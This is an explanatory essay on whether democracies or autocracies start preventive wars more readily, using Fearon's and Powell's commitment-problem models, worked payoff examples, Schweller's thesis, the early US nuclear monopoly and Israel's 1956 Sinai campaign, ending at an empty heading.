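# Whether Democracies or Autocracies Start Preventive Wars More Easily

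## Why a declining state may attack, and where domestic politics enters

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Its leaders see a rival gaining on them, conclude that any future fight or negotiation will go worse than one today, and attack while they still have the advantage. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

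Political scientists disagree about whether a state's form of government affects how readily it starts a preventive war. The modern debate dates from Randall Schweller's claim, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), that no democracy has ever started one. Critics have disputed both the claim and the cases behind it. Others think the more important difference is among autocracies, and depends on whether anyone at home can punish the dictator.

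### Preventive and preemptive war

Political scientist Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) gives the standard account of the motive for preventive war. Levy traces it to leaders' perception that their military power and potential are falling relative to a rising adversary's, and their fear of what will follow. A state whose army and economy are growing can still have the motive if its rival is growing faster. Levy expects the motive to be stronger when the decline is faster, the eventual gap is wider, a later war is more likely, and the odds of winning now with acceptable losses are better.

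A preemptive war, by contrast, begins when a state believes that an enemy attack is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. Levy classifies Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as preemptive. Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because Iraq was about to gain a capability, not about to invade. The raid was also a preventive strike, a limited attack meant to stop a rival from crossing some threshold of power. Such a strike need not lead to war. A state that preempts would often prefer no war at all, whereas a state acting preventively wants the war, in the sense that it would demand enormous concessions to call off the attack.

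A declining state that wants war need not want to fire first. Levy points out in *Preventive War* (2011) that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the growth of Russian power but insisted on letting Russia mobilize before them.

Levy also doubts that preventive wars form a distinct class. Most wars have several causes, and he knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation that contributes to some wars, and reserves the term "preventive war" for those in which it was the primary cause. Other scholars use broader definitions, and some include wars fought to avoid a loss of prestige or to rescue an international order that seems about to break down. The choice of definition affects which governments count as having started preventive wars. The narrow definition used here is a military response to an expected loss of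 relative power.

### The commitment problem

Decline alone does not explain why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over territory, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory's value by fighting. On average, the first state can expect war to leave it with 50 percent of that value, and its opponent can expect 30 percent. Both would do better with any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 percent.

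In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever miss such a deal. One of his answers is private information, because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, and preventive war is an instance of it. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep offering them once it has grown stronger, because it will then be able to extract more and no authority above states can enforce the promise. If the declining state expects bad enough terms later, it does better to fight now, even though a lasting deal on today's terms would suit both sides better than war.

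On this account, a state may attack even when both sides agree about who is stronger and who is rising, and neither misreads the other's character. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. He gives the example of Russia and Austria before 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove any reason for a German or Austrian attack. But once Russia grew stronger, Austria would have been unable to resist a more assertive Russian policy, so Russia would have been drawn into one whatever it had promised. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but that it did not cause the First World War alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

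The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to fight now. The rising state can partly solve its own commitment problem by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. In Fearon's reading, the old European practice of "compensation" did this. A power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

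Preemption can also involve a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that preemption and preventive war share a structure, because a state that gives up the chance to strike first hands that chance to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power. In Powell's general condition for war, no promise the rising state can credibly make will buy off its opponent if the amount it could secure by fighting grows by more, from one period to the next, than the surplus that peace preserves. That surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could get from war. The shift must therefore be both large and fast, so gradual shifts are less dangerous,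 which matters for the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

### A worked example

A small example adapted from Fearon's model illustrates the declining state's choice. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war takes all of it permanently. All payoffs are averages per period. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1 = 0.6, but from the next period on this falls to p2 = 0.4. War reduces its payoff by c = 0.1. The discount factor d = 0.9, which measures patience, means that a payoff one period away counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today. The first period therefore has a weight of 1 − d = 0.1 in the average, and all later periods together have a weight of 0.9.

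If the declining state attacks now, it expects

p1 − c = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

If it waits, the best the rising state can do is to concede everything in the first period, which is worth 1. After that, the rising state is stronger and demands as much as it can get without provoking a war. It leaves its opponent exactly what a later war would yield, p2 − c = 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most

(1 − d) + d(p2 − c) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

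Since 0.5 is more than 0.37, the declining state attacks. A permanent division of 0.55 to 0.45, for instance, would be better for both states than war, but the rising state would have no reason to honor it after the first period.

The model so far leaves out domestic politics. Suppose the declining state's leader faces a political penalty, k, for attacking first without provocation, such as lost votes, a revolt in the legislature, or removal by colleagues. Attacking is then worth 0.5 − k, while waiting is still worth 0.37, so the penalty prevents the war only if it exceeds 0.13. A leader who expects a smaller penalty attacks anyway, so knowing that a penalty exists is not enough to predict whether the state will attack.

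It might seem that any extra cost of war would work just as well. It does not. Raise c from 0.1 to 0.3, so that every war is three times as expensive for the declining state. Attacking now yields 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. But a later war would also be more expensive, and the rising state, knowing this, will leave its opponent only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 in each later period. Waiting is now worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the declining state still attacks. The extra 0.2 has narrowed the gap between the two options from 0.13 to 0.11. The same 0.2, falling only on an unprovoked attack, would have prevented the war with room to spare. A cost attached to every war makes fighting less attractive today and makes the state easier to push around tomorrow, and the two effects nearly cancel. In this example c would have to pass 0.5, half the value of everything in dispute, before the declining state chose to wait.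 (Above 0.4 the rising state is already taking everything in later periods, so further costs cannot weaken its opponent's position any more.)

Immanuel Kant made the oldest argument for peaceful democracies, that citizens who must bear the hardships of war will hesitate to start one, while a monarch who bears none may go to war on a whim. His argument is mostly about c. In the example, a public that dislikes all wars equally does little to stop a preventive one. A public or party committee does more if it tolerates war in answer to aggression but punishes leaders who start one unprovoked. If the penalty also fell on a leader who went to war later, in answer to the rising state's demands, k would have to exceed 0.4 instead of 0.13 to deter a preventive war.

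These results depend on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes every demand and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell lets the declining state make the offers. Suppose war costs each side 0.1. The stronger rival would accept 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in later periods, which leaves the declining state 0.5 as well, and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is better than war, so the declining state would not attack even without a domestic penalty. If its chance of winning had fallen to 0.3 instead of 0.4, waiting would be worth only 0.46 and it would attack. Raising the costs of war also favors peace more in Powell's version, because the declining state keeps the savings. Real bargaining presumably lies between the two versions. The case that k is especially important is strongest where the rising state will be able to dictate terms.

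### Other ways into the calculation

Domestic politics can enter most directly through a penalty for attacking, but a leader's time horizon also matters. Levy suggests that elections may shorten it. An elected leader bears the political consequences of a war fought now, but can leave the consequences of decline to a successor. In the example, lowering d below about 0.71 makes waiting the better choice even with no penalty, because the generous first period then outweighs the meager ones that follow. Levy also cites psychological evidence that suggests the opposite effect. People tend to take larger risks when they face losses, and they discount future losses less than future gains. Both tendencies may make leaders who see their country declining readier to gamble than a simple calculation suggests.

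The domestic penalty can also be negative. Powell models a state with two factions, one in office and one out of it. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chances of staying in office, that faction may reject a settlement that would leave the country as a whole better off but the faction more likely to lose power. The faction out of office would promise its rivals a share of the benefits in return for peace, but once in office it would have no reason to keep that promise. In this model, war is more likely the more victory strengthens the rulers' hold on office and the less they have to share with the other faction. Germany before 1914 is the usual example. Many historians argue that its elites feared the Russian army and the rise of social democracy at home, and saw war as an answer to both.

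Powell's model does not distinguish between democracies and dictatorships. The sign of k depends on how a country's leaders gain and lose power, so the argument needs a way to sort countries on that basis.

### Measuring regime type

Researchers mostly use three datasets to measure how democratic countries are, including Polity and V-Dem. The Polity project scores countries for each year since 1800 on a scale from −10 to +10, based on how they choose their chief executive, how far other institutions constrain that person, and how open political competition is. Researchers commonly count a score of 6 or more as a democracy, though some set the line at 7. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts about specific features of government and combines their answers statistically. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and reflects,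 among other things, clean elections, the breadth of the suffrage, and freedom of speech and association.

Both measures are better at separating democracies from autocracies than at telling one autocracy from another. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built their data to distinguish among autocracies. They classify the autocracies of 1946 to 2010 by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces: a ruling party, the military as an institution, a royal family, or a single person. In a personalist dictatorship, the last of these, no elite group can reliably remove the leader. A party-run state and a personalist one may have similar democracy scores but differ greatly in k, because the party's politburo may be able to dismiss a leader who starts a war and loses it. Jessica Weeks's typology of autocracies rests on the same distinction.

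How researchers define democracy also affects which historical cases they count. Much of the early statistical work used Melvin Small and J. David Singer's definition, which required regular elections with free opposition parties, a parliament at least equal in power to the executive, and voting rights for at least 10 percent of adults. Under that definition, many nineteenth-century states with narrow electorates count as democracies. A stricter standard leaves far fewer democracies before 1945, and therefore fewer chances for a democracy to have started a preventive war.

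### The democratic peace

The best-known finding about regimes and war is that democracies rarely if ever fight each other. Levy reviewed the early evidence in *Domestic Politics and War* (1988) and counted between zero and a handful of wars between democracies in two centuries, depending on the definition of democracy. He called this "as close as anything we have to an empirical law" in international relations. The studies he reviewed also found that democracies had been in proportionally as many wars as other states and were at most slightly less likely to start them. Some scholars suspect that a third factor, such as trade or shared interests, produces both democracy and peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the association.

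The democratic peace does not settle whether democracies or autocracies start preventive wars more easily. It concerns pairs of democracies, whereas a democracy in decline may well face a rising autocracy. A democracy could live at peace with every other democracy and still attack a dictatorship that was about to acquire a nuclear weapon. The finding also covers wars of every kind, and a country could fight as often as its neighbors without ever starting a war merely because it expected to be weaker in ten years.

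### What the dispute is about

Most positions in the debate come down to different beliefs about the penalty k, starting with its size. American opinion before and after the invasion of Iraq was mixed. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), a poll before the invasion found that 66 percent preferred deterrence and 25 percent preferred preventive war. In November 2003, 76 percent agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. Support for acting first rose steeply, however, when pollsters described a specific threat. A good part of the public and of Congress still regarded preventive war as illegitimate. The penalty therefore seems to exist, but it may be small when leaders propose a particular war.

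Scholars also disagree about who can punish a leader for starting a preventive war. Voters can, as can a legislature that refuses money or a cabinet that rebels, but others could too. In 1914, German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not need a parliamentary majority to stay in office, yet he still worried that the Social Democrats would vote war credits only for a defensive war. If parties, officers or a politburo can punish an autocrat in the same way, the distinction between democracies and autocracies may be the wrong one to use.

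Bethmann's case also suggests that a leader may be able to lower the penalty. He still risked war despite the Social Democrats, but he insisted that Russia mobilize first so that the war would look defensive. As Fearon notes, he also avoided asking London pointed questions that might have exposed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. A leader who can provoke the rival into moving first, or persuade the public that an attack is imminent when it is not, may lower k enough that it no longer prevents war. How often elected leaders can do this, and whether a legislature or a free press makes it harder for them than it was for Bethmann, are questions for the historical cases.

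## Schweller's case that democracies do not start preventive wars

Schweller begins *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* by observing that power has often shifted from one leading state to another, but only some of those shifts led to war. This is a problem for realists, who explain international politics mainly by the power of states and the absence of any authority above them. They have long regarded uneven growth as a major cause of war. By strict realist logic, a dominant state that is losing ground should attack its challenger while it can still win.

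The theories Schweller set out to correct did little to explain why democracies would not start preventive wars. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who developed power transition theory, expected war when a dissatisfied challenger drew roughly level with the dominant state, usually with the challenger attacking. Organski's list of conditions that make war more likely included a rapid rise and the lack of any tradition of friendship between the two states, but not how either state was governed. Robert Gilpin thought preventive war might well be a declining power's most attractive option, and Hans Morgenthau considered it a natural product of the balance of power. Schweller agrees with Levy that perceived decline gives leaders a motive for preventive war, but adds that their response depends on the kind of state they govern and the kind they face.

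### What declining states do instead

Schweller distinguishes four ways a declining state can respond to a rising challenger. It can accommodate the challenger, conceding some of what it wants and adjusting to its new position. It can also form defensive alliances, build up its own forces (internal balancing), or attack. Its choice depends on the regimes of both states.

| Declining state | Rising state | Expected response |
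|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | Accommodation |
| Democracy | Autocracy | Defensive alliances, with some internal balancing |
| Autocracy | Either | Preventive war or a defensive alliance |

The peaceful responses make waiting more attractive. In the worked example, attacking was worth 0.5, and the declining state attacked because it expected to keep only 0.3 in later periods. If it had expected to keep more than about 0.44, it would have waited, even with no domestic penalty for attacking.

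An alliance can produce that result by improving the declining state's odds in a later war. If allies raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.55, the rising state must leave it 0.45 to avoid a war, and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505. Accommodation produces the same result if the rising state would voluntarily leave its rival 0.45, even though it could leave only 0.3 without provoking a war. A declining democracy might expect such moderation from another democracy. Michael Doyle, whose work Schweller draws on, argued that liberal states respect one another's independence. The rising democracy still cannot commit itself to moderation, but its rival has less to fear from the peace that follows.

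A democracy may refrain from preventive war because starting one would hurt its leader politically, or because it has reliable allies and faces a challenger it can tolerate. A correlation between democracy and restraint cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves domestic constraints on leaders.

British policy around 1900 shows that factors other than regime type can influence how a state responds to a rising power. Britain accepted American predominance in the Western Hemisphere, which fits the table. But in 1902 it allied with Japan, which was rising quickly and was not a democracy. Under Schweller's scheme, it should have sought allies against Japan. Britain was more worried about Russia, and a state with several rivals may seek an alliance with one of them for reasons unrelated to that rival's form of government.

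Schweller makes a weaker prediction about autocracies than about democracies. He does not think that every declining autocracy attacks, and he mentions France in 1866, when Napoleon III stood aside as Prussia defeated Austria and took control of northern Germany. In his theory, autocracy removes an obstacle to preventive war but does not give a state a reason to start one. An autocracy that stays at peace is therefore not evidence against the theory, but a single clear case of a democracy starting a preventive war would be strong evidence against it.

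### Why elected leaders would hold back

Morgenthau, the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie and others had made versions of the claim early in the Cold War, before Schweller's article. Schweller developed it into a systematic argument based on public opinion and how it reaches a leader. The political scientist Scott Silverstone examined Schweller's reasons in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), a few weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

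Schweller adopts Kant's argument about the costs of war and adds that citizens will be especially unwilling to bear them in a preventive war, because nobody has attacked them and the government can justify the fighting only with a forecast. Silverstone objects that all wars are costly, so aversion to costs doesn't explain why democracies would avoid preventive war in particular. The objection seems right about Kant's part of the argument, as the worked example showed, but Schweller's addition is harder to dismiss. If voters would accept 10,000 deaths in answer to an invasion but only 1,000 on the strength of a forecast, that difference discourages preventive war in particular. This works only if voters can tell a preventive war from a defensive one, and a government that wants war will try to make that difficult.

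A leader who wins a preventive war also cannot prove that the rival would otherwise have attacked later, or that the later war would have been worse. Voters see the casualties but not the disaster the war may have averted, so they give leaders little reward for foresight. This argument assumes that leaders care a good deal about the next election and that voters doubt the forecast. But rulers who don't face voters are uncertain about the future too. Bismarck, who answered to a king, said he had always opposed fighting a war merely because it might come later on worse terms, since he could not "look into Providence's cards." Any careful ruler might reason as he did, and only the electoral risk is specific to democracies.

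The public's doubts about forecasts of war will also depend on the rival. Silverstone notes that citizens may give up hope of peace if the rival's character or past conduct has convinced them that war is coming. A rising autocracy with a record of aggression is most likely to convince them, and it is also the kind of rival a democracy has most reason to fear. Distrust of forecasts should therefore restrain a democracy least against such a rival.

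A public that will not fight over a future threat may not pay to prepare for one either, which helps to explain why Schweller expects democracies to rely on allies. He quotes Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, answering Churchill's charge that he had done too little to rearm in 1935. Baldwin said he could think of nothing more certain to lose him the election than telling the country it must rearm against Germany. Voters who resist rearmament would presumably oppose a preventive attack even more, and a government that has not rearmed has less to attack with. An outside observer therefore cannot tell whether a democracy stayed at peace because it lacked forces or because it refused to fight for moral or political reasons.

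Of Schweller's arguments, the moral one applies most directly to preventive war. He holds that a democracy's policies must eventually conform to its citizens' values. He thinks people who live under governments founded on individual liberty will recoil from the idea that their own future safety might justify killing soldiers and civilians who have not attacked them. The argument works only if the public holds this view firmly enough to keep it when faced with a particular enemy. The Carnegie Council found that American support for striking first rises sharply once pollsters describe a specific threat, which suggests that many people do not hold it that firmly.

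Moral standards on preventive war have also changed over time, and not only in democracies. Schweller observes that the classic doctrine of just war permitted it. The judges at Nuremberg adopted a much stricter standard from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who had allowed anticipatory force only when the need for self-defense was "instant and overwhelming." Some of the reluctance that Schweller attributes to democracy may therefore reflect newer international norms, which dictators at least claim to accept. Moral feeling can also favor war. Schweller cites the historian Ernest May, who traced the American war with Spain in 1898 to humanitarian sentiment. A public that can demand a war to rescue foreigners might also accept a preventive war if the government presented it as a rescue.

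Institutions matter most when a leader wants war and the public does not. A legislature may then block it, depending on the country's constitution. The historian Alfred Vagts observed that most proposals for preventive war had come from aristocrats in secret councils. The diplomat George Kennan thought that the American separation of powers ruled out the secrecy and speed such a war would require. Both arguments assume that public debate would turn opinion against the war, or at least take too long. In 2002, however, after months of open debate, 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House voted to authorize force against Iraq. A legislature prevents a war only if most of its members oppose it. If they support it, their votes spread the blame and probably reduce the leader's penalty if the war goes badly.

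### The historical test

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* tests these ideas with a historical survey and several case studies. According to Silverstone's account of the results, nondemocratic states started every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's war against Athens to Nazi Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. The other attackers scholars cite most often include Louis XIV, Frederick the Great, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and imperial Japan.

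These governments had little in common except that they were not democracies. Wilhelm's chancellor worried about how the Social Democrats would vote on war credits, a kind of worry Hitler did not have. Sorting states only into democracies and nondemocracies cannot show whether the attackers were the least constrained autocrats.

Schweller's definitions narrow the claim. He counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths as wars, following the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset. The project lists 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980, 67 between states and 51 between a state and an opponent outside the state system, typically in a colonial war. Schweller excludes imperialism because an empire's control over a colony differs from a great power's dealings with a rival. His definition of democracy requires legal rights and economic freedom as well as political freedom,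 though he says the legal and economic requirements did not change how he classified any case.

Each of these choices is reasonable, since a theory about great powers overtaking one another should not have to explain colonial campaigns or single air raids. But raids and campaigns against weak opponents burden voters least, and Schweller explains democratic restraint largely by the burden that war places on them. His survey therefore supports a claim about large wars between serious rivals, but provides much less evidence about whether democracies use force preventively in general.

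The claim in the abstract of Schweller's article covers every democracy, but his survey result covers only great powers. The difference matters for Israel, which Schweller discusses at some length. He cites work on the preventive aspects of its 1982 war in Lebanon and notes that military spending took up almost half of its national budget between 1966 and 1975. One could argue that a theory of dominant powers in decline does not apply to a small state under so severe a threat. That argument would protect the result for great powers but not the claim about every democracy. The same is true for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, if it was preventive. The argument also implies that a sufficiently threatened democracy may behave differently, which would make the severity of the threat part of the explanation.

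Schweller's cases include France, which let German troops reoccupy the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936. Most historians he cites see this as a turning point, but he acknowledges that Stephen Schuker disagrees, arguing that Germany was already much stronger than France and Britain combined. If Schuker is right, the French had sufficient military reasons to hold back.

The American response to Soviet power after 1945 is a better test, because the United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years and then lost it. Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for American preventive action because he thought a war between two nuclear-armed powers would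 be far worse. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the secretary of defense and the Air Force chief of staff recommended that President Truman consider a plan to strike the Soviet Union with about 100 atomic bombs.

Truman did not attack, but it is unclear how much democracy had to do with it. Silverstone notes that the United States had 13 atomic weapons in July 1947. During the Berlin crisis it had about 50, half as many as the plan required, and 32 bombers able to carry them. Even a ruthless government might have doubted that it could cripple the Soviet Union and then stop the Red Army in Europe. Silverstone concludes that moral limits were never really tested in these years. There is some evidence against this view. Truman made no crash effort to build a force that could carry out such a war, and spent that time on proposals for international control of nuclear weapons. A government's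 arsenal partly reflects what it is prepared to do, so the shortage of bombs was partly connected to the reluctance to use them.

The evidence for a domestic constraint is stronger in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. NSC-68, the government's main statement of Cold War strategy, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 20 atomic bombs and would have 200 by mid-1954, when a decisive surprise attack on the United States might be possible. Yet it ruled out preventive war, explaining that many Americans would find a surprise attack on the Soviet Union repugnant and would doubt that it was just. Later that year, Truman told the public that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators," and he dismissed the commandant of the Air War College, who had spoken in favor of it.

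NSC-68 complicates Schweller's account. It said that Americans would probably rally behind a preventive war once it began, and it raised concerns about the moral damage that would follow, but it did not predict that voters would punish the president. If that was the administration's real view, the restraint came at least partly from officials' own beliefs about what their country should do. Such beliefs can be as effective as an electoral penalty, but they depend on who holds office. Louis Johnson, the same administration's secretary of defense, privately favored preventive war.

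The United States instead organized NATO against the rising autocracy and, after some hesitation about the expense, rearmed, which fits Schweller's scheme well. But the success of that policy makes the case harder to interpret, because the United States had less need of a preventive war once it had strong allies. Historians who have studied the episode closely disagree about why the United States did not start one. Of the three main studies Silverstone reviews, two credit both strategic difficulties and moral objections, while George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* credits American democratic norms.

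### Whether the argument implies "never"

None of Schweller's reasons implies that a democracy could never start a preventive war. Losses can be small, voters can believe a forecast, fear can outweigh moral objections, and a legislature can vote yes. Each reason makes such a war less likely, and together they might make it rare. Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, made this weaker claim when he said that democracies do not engage in preventive attacks "except with great difficulty." The word "never" in Schweller's abstract describes what he found in the record and does not follow from the theory. If democracies have seldom been in a position to start a preventive war, we would expect to find no cases even if they were only less likely to start one.

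Schweller limits the argument in a footnote, saying that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war on strong opponents "but not weak" ones. This is a large exception, because a weak state can also give a stronger one a motive to attack. In Levy's account, the stronger state has that motive if it expects a later war to bring heavier losses or a less certain victory, even if the rising state will not overtake it. A much weaker state that is close to building a nuclear weapon, as American officials said Iraq was, meets that condition.

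Suppose a democracy has a 95 percent chance of beating such a state today, at a cost of only 0.02, so attacking is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Once the weaker state has the bomb, the democracy's chance of winning falls only to 90 percent, but the cost of fighting rises to 0.3. The weaker state could then leave the democracy as little as 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 without provoking a war. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so it would take a domestic penalty of more than 0.29 to prevent the attack, compared with 0.13 in the original example.

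The penalty is also likely to be smaller in such a case. If the leader can promise a short war, without conscription or a noticeable rise in taxes, most voters have little at stake, and moral objections are almost the only restraint left. In *Democratic Militarism*, Caverley goes further and argues that democracies can be aggressive, in part because they are likely to defeat very weak opponents whatever the stakes. An aggressive state may then fight and win many expensive wars over trivial matters. Governments are often wrong about which wars will be short. A democracy can start a preventive war because its leaders and voters expect it to be short and inexpensive, and discover their mistake only after making the decision that Schweller's constraints were supposed to prevent.

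## The case that democracies also start preventive wars

Schweller's critics most emphasize Israel's attack on Egypt in October 1956, the subject of Levy and Gochal's *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001). Israel held competitive elections and its prime minister needed his cabinet's support, yet it attacked a neighbor that was rearming.

### The road to Sinai

In September 1955 Egypt arranged to buy weapons from communist Czechoslovakia in unprecedented quantities. A purchase like this shifts power in a single step, as completing a strategic railway or a nuclear program can, and Levy lists such arms purchases among the events that have given states a motive for preventive war. The shift is delayed because crews have to train and units have to learn to use the equipment together. Until then, the other side still has its advantage but expects to lose it. How long Israel's advantage would last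 depended on how fast the Egyptian army could absorb the weapons.

Israel's leaders were already divided about war before the deal. Motti Golani's *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* (2010) describes a struggle between Moshe Sharett and Moshe Dayan. Sharett, who became prime minister in late 1953 and later served as foreign minister, thought the Arab states would eventually accept Israel, and that until then it should stay strong and not start a war. Dayan, the army's chief of staff, believed Israel was losing the deterrence it had won in 1948 and 1949 and needed a "second round" soon, preferably against Egypt. He tried to bring one about through heavier reprisals for cross-border attacks, but Sharett thwarted him. David Ben-Gurion, who returned as defense minister in February 1955 and as prime minister that November, agreed with Dayan that another war was unavoidable, but thought it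 much riskier than Dayan did.

News of the arms deal at first prevented a war. In the autumn of 1955, Israel had decided to risk a wider war by seizing the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships. When the deal became public, Ben-Gurion told the government and the army that Israel would not take that risk until it had secured weapons of its own in response.

In June 1956, Ben-Gurion removed the political obstacle by forcing Sharett out of the Foreign Ministry, and Dayan and the defense official Shimon Peres removed the military one by signing a secret agreement with France. France would supply modern weapons for air and ground warfare, and Israel would help the French fight the rebellion in Algeria by providing intelligence and, if necessary, attacking Egyptian targets. The first shipment arrived on July 24, two days before Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized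 the Suez Canal Company.

Britain and France wanted to retake the canal but had no pretext. In talks at Sèvres, outside Paris, from October 22 to 24, they and Israel adopted a plan that Dayan had proposed. Israel would land a small force near the canal. Britain and France would then order both armies to pull back and, when Egypt refused as expected, intervene to "restore peace." The French navy would guard Israel's coast, and French pilots would fly from Israeli bases. On October 29 Israeli paratroopers landed about 40 miles east of the canal. The Israeli government told its citizens and the United States that this was a large reprisal for terrorist attacks from Egyptian territory.

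### How much of the decision was preventive

In a later summary, Levy writes that Israel would not have launched the Sinai campaign if it had not expected Egyptian power to grow, but that other conditions were also necessary for the war. Levy adds that Israeli leaders felt this preventive motive more strongly because they thought a second round of war was coming whatever they did, and because they had at first failed to get arms from France or the United States.

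By October 1956, however, Israel had French arms. This should have weakened the preventive motive, since Israel no longer faced Egypt's rearmament alone. But French help also improved Israel's odds in an immediate war, and the offer of a joint attack would not last. Suppose, in the worked example, that French weapons raise the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.46, and the advantage of attacking shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04. If allied forces also raise its chance of winning today from 0.6 to 0.8, attacking is worth 0.7 and the advantage grows to 0.24. Schweller expects declining democracies to seek allies instead of fighting, but in 1956 Israel's allies made the attack possible.

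Egypt's rise may also have been smaller than this account implies. In *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (2009), Guy Laron used Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army had serious difficulty absorbing the weapons. He found that Israeli military intelligence still judged the Egyptian army no match for Israel's after the deal. According to Golani, Egypt had received only a small part of the weapons by the time of the attack and had not yet put those into operation.

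This is strong evidence that Israel was not preempting an imminent attack. It is weaker evidence against prevention, because a state acting preventively attacks while it is still superior. The Czechoslovak and Soviet reports describe problems that Israel's leaders may not have known about. The Israeli assessments matter more, but how much depends on how far ahead the analysts were looking. If they expected Israel's superiority to last for years, the shift they expected was neither large nor fast, and Powell's model gives little reason for war. But their assessments would be consistent with a preventive attack if they meant only that Egypt was weak for the time being.

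Other explanations put less weight on Egypt's rearmament. In *The Domestic Sources of Israel's Decision to Launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign* (2015), Laron argues that domestic causes were as influential as external ones. Mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had caused a severe economic crisis. Ben-Gurion, the bosses of the ruling Mapai party and the army then formed a "war coalition", each expecting a war to serve its own interests. This resembles Powell's model of a ruling faction that expects to gain at home from fighting (a negative k). An essay in Quillette (2026) presents the campaign as one of three Israeli attempts to reshape the whole region by war.

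The dates are another difficulty, since Dayan already wanted a war before Egypt bought the weapons. He thought Israeli deterrence was fading, which was itself an argument for fighting sooner, but the arms deal cannot have been the source of that view. The deal probably mattered more to Ben-Gurion, who had to decide. There is good evidence that fear of Egypt's future strength contributed to the war, but it is much more doubtful that this fear was the primary cause, as Levy's own definition of a preventive war requires.

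### What Schweller can answer

Schweller's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths does not exclude the Sinai campaign, which the Correlates of War project counts as a war between states. His exception for weak opponents seems more likely to exclude it, because Israeli intelligence had a low opinion of the Egyptian army. But the target of a preventive war is usually beatable at the time, or there would be little point in attacking it. If being beatable were enough to make an opponent weak, the exception would cover most preventive wars. The exception makes more sense if it covers only states that would stay weak even after their rise, and Israel's leaders feared that Egypt would not stay weak.

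Schweller might do better to reply that Israel was not yet a settled democracy than to limit his theory to great powers, which would give up the general claim. Golani says the army and the elected government had not yet established a proper relationship. Dayan openly confronted Sharett while Sharett was prime minister, and worked to bring Ben-Gurion back into the government. But if Dayan's influence explains the war, civilian control of the army may do more than elections to restrain a democracy.

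Sharett's opposition to starting a war is the best evidence for Schweller's argument. He had enough support among his colleagues to block steps toward war, even after Ben-Gurion replaced him as prime minister. The government also evidently preferred to present the attack as a reprisal, which suggests it expected trouble, at home or abroad, if it admitted what it was doing. The constraint was real, but it depended heavily on one minister keeping his post, and the government could get past it without an election or a vote in parliament.

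Britain and France, both established democracies, joined the attack, but their motives were less clearly preventive. British Prime Minister Anthony Eden said he would not let another Hitler grow dangerously powerful, though his government's main concerns were the canal and the oil that passed through it. France wanted to cut off a supposed source of support for the Algerian rebels. Neither country was fighting a preventive war in the narrow sense of a war fought over an expected loss of relative military power.

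The Suez war shows how much the domestic penalty for going to war can vary among democracies facing the same opponent. Eden met resistance from the opposition and some of his own ministers, and his legal advisers told him that he had no lawful ground for war. He resorted to half-truths and lies, and he lost office afterward. French leaders could count on public support because they presented the expedition as part of the war in Algeria. In Israel, the demonstrators Golani describes opposed giving Sinai back. Eden's fall is hard to interpret because the expedition failed, and he might have faced no penalty if it had succeeded.

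### Motives and labels

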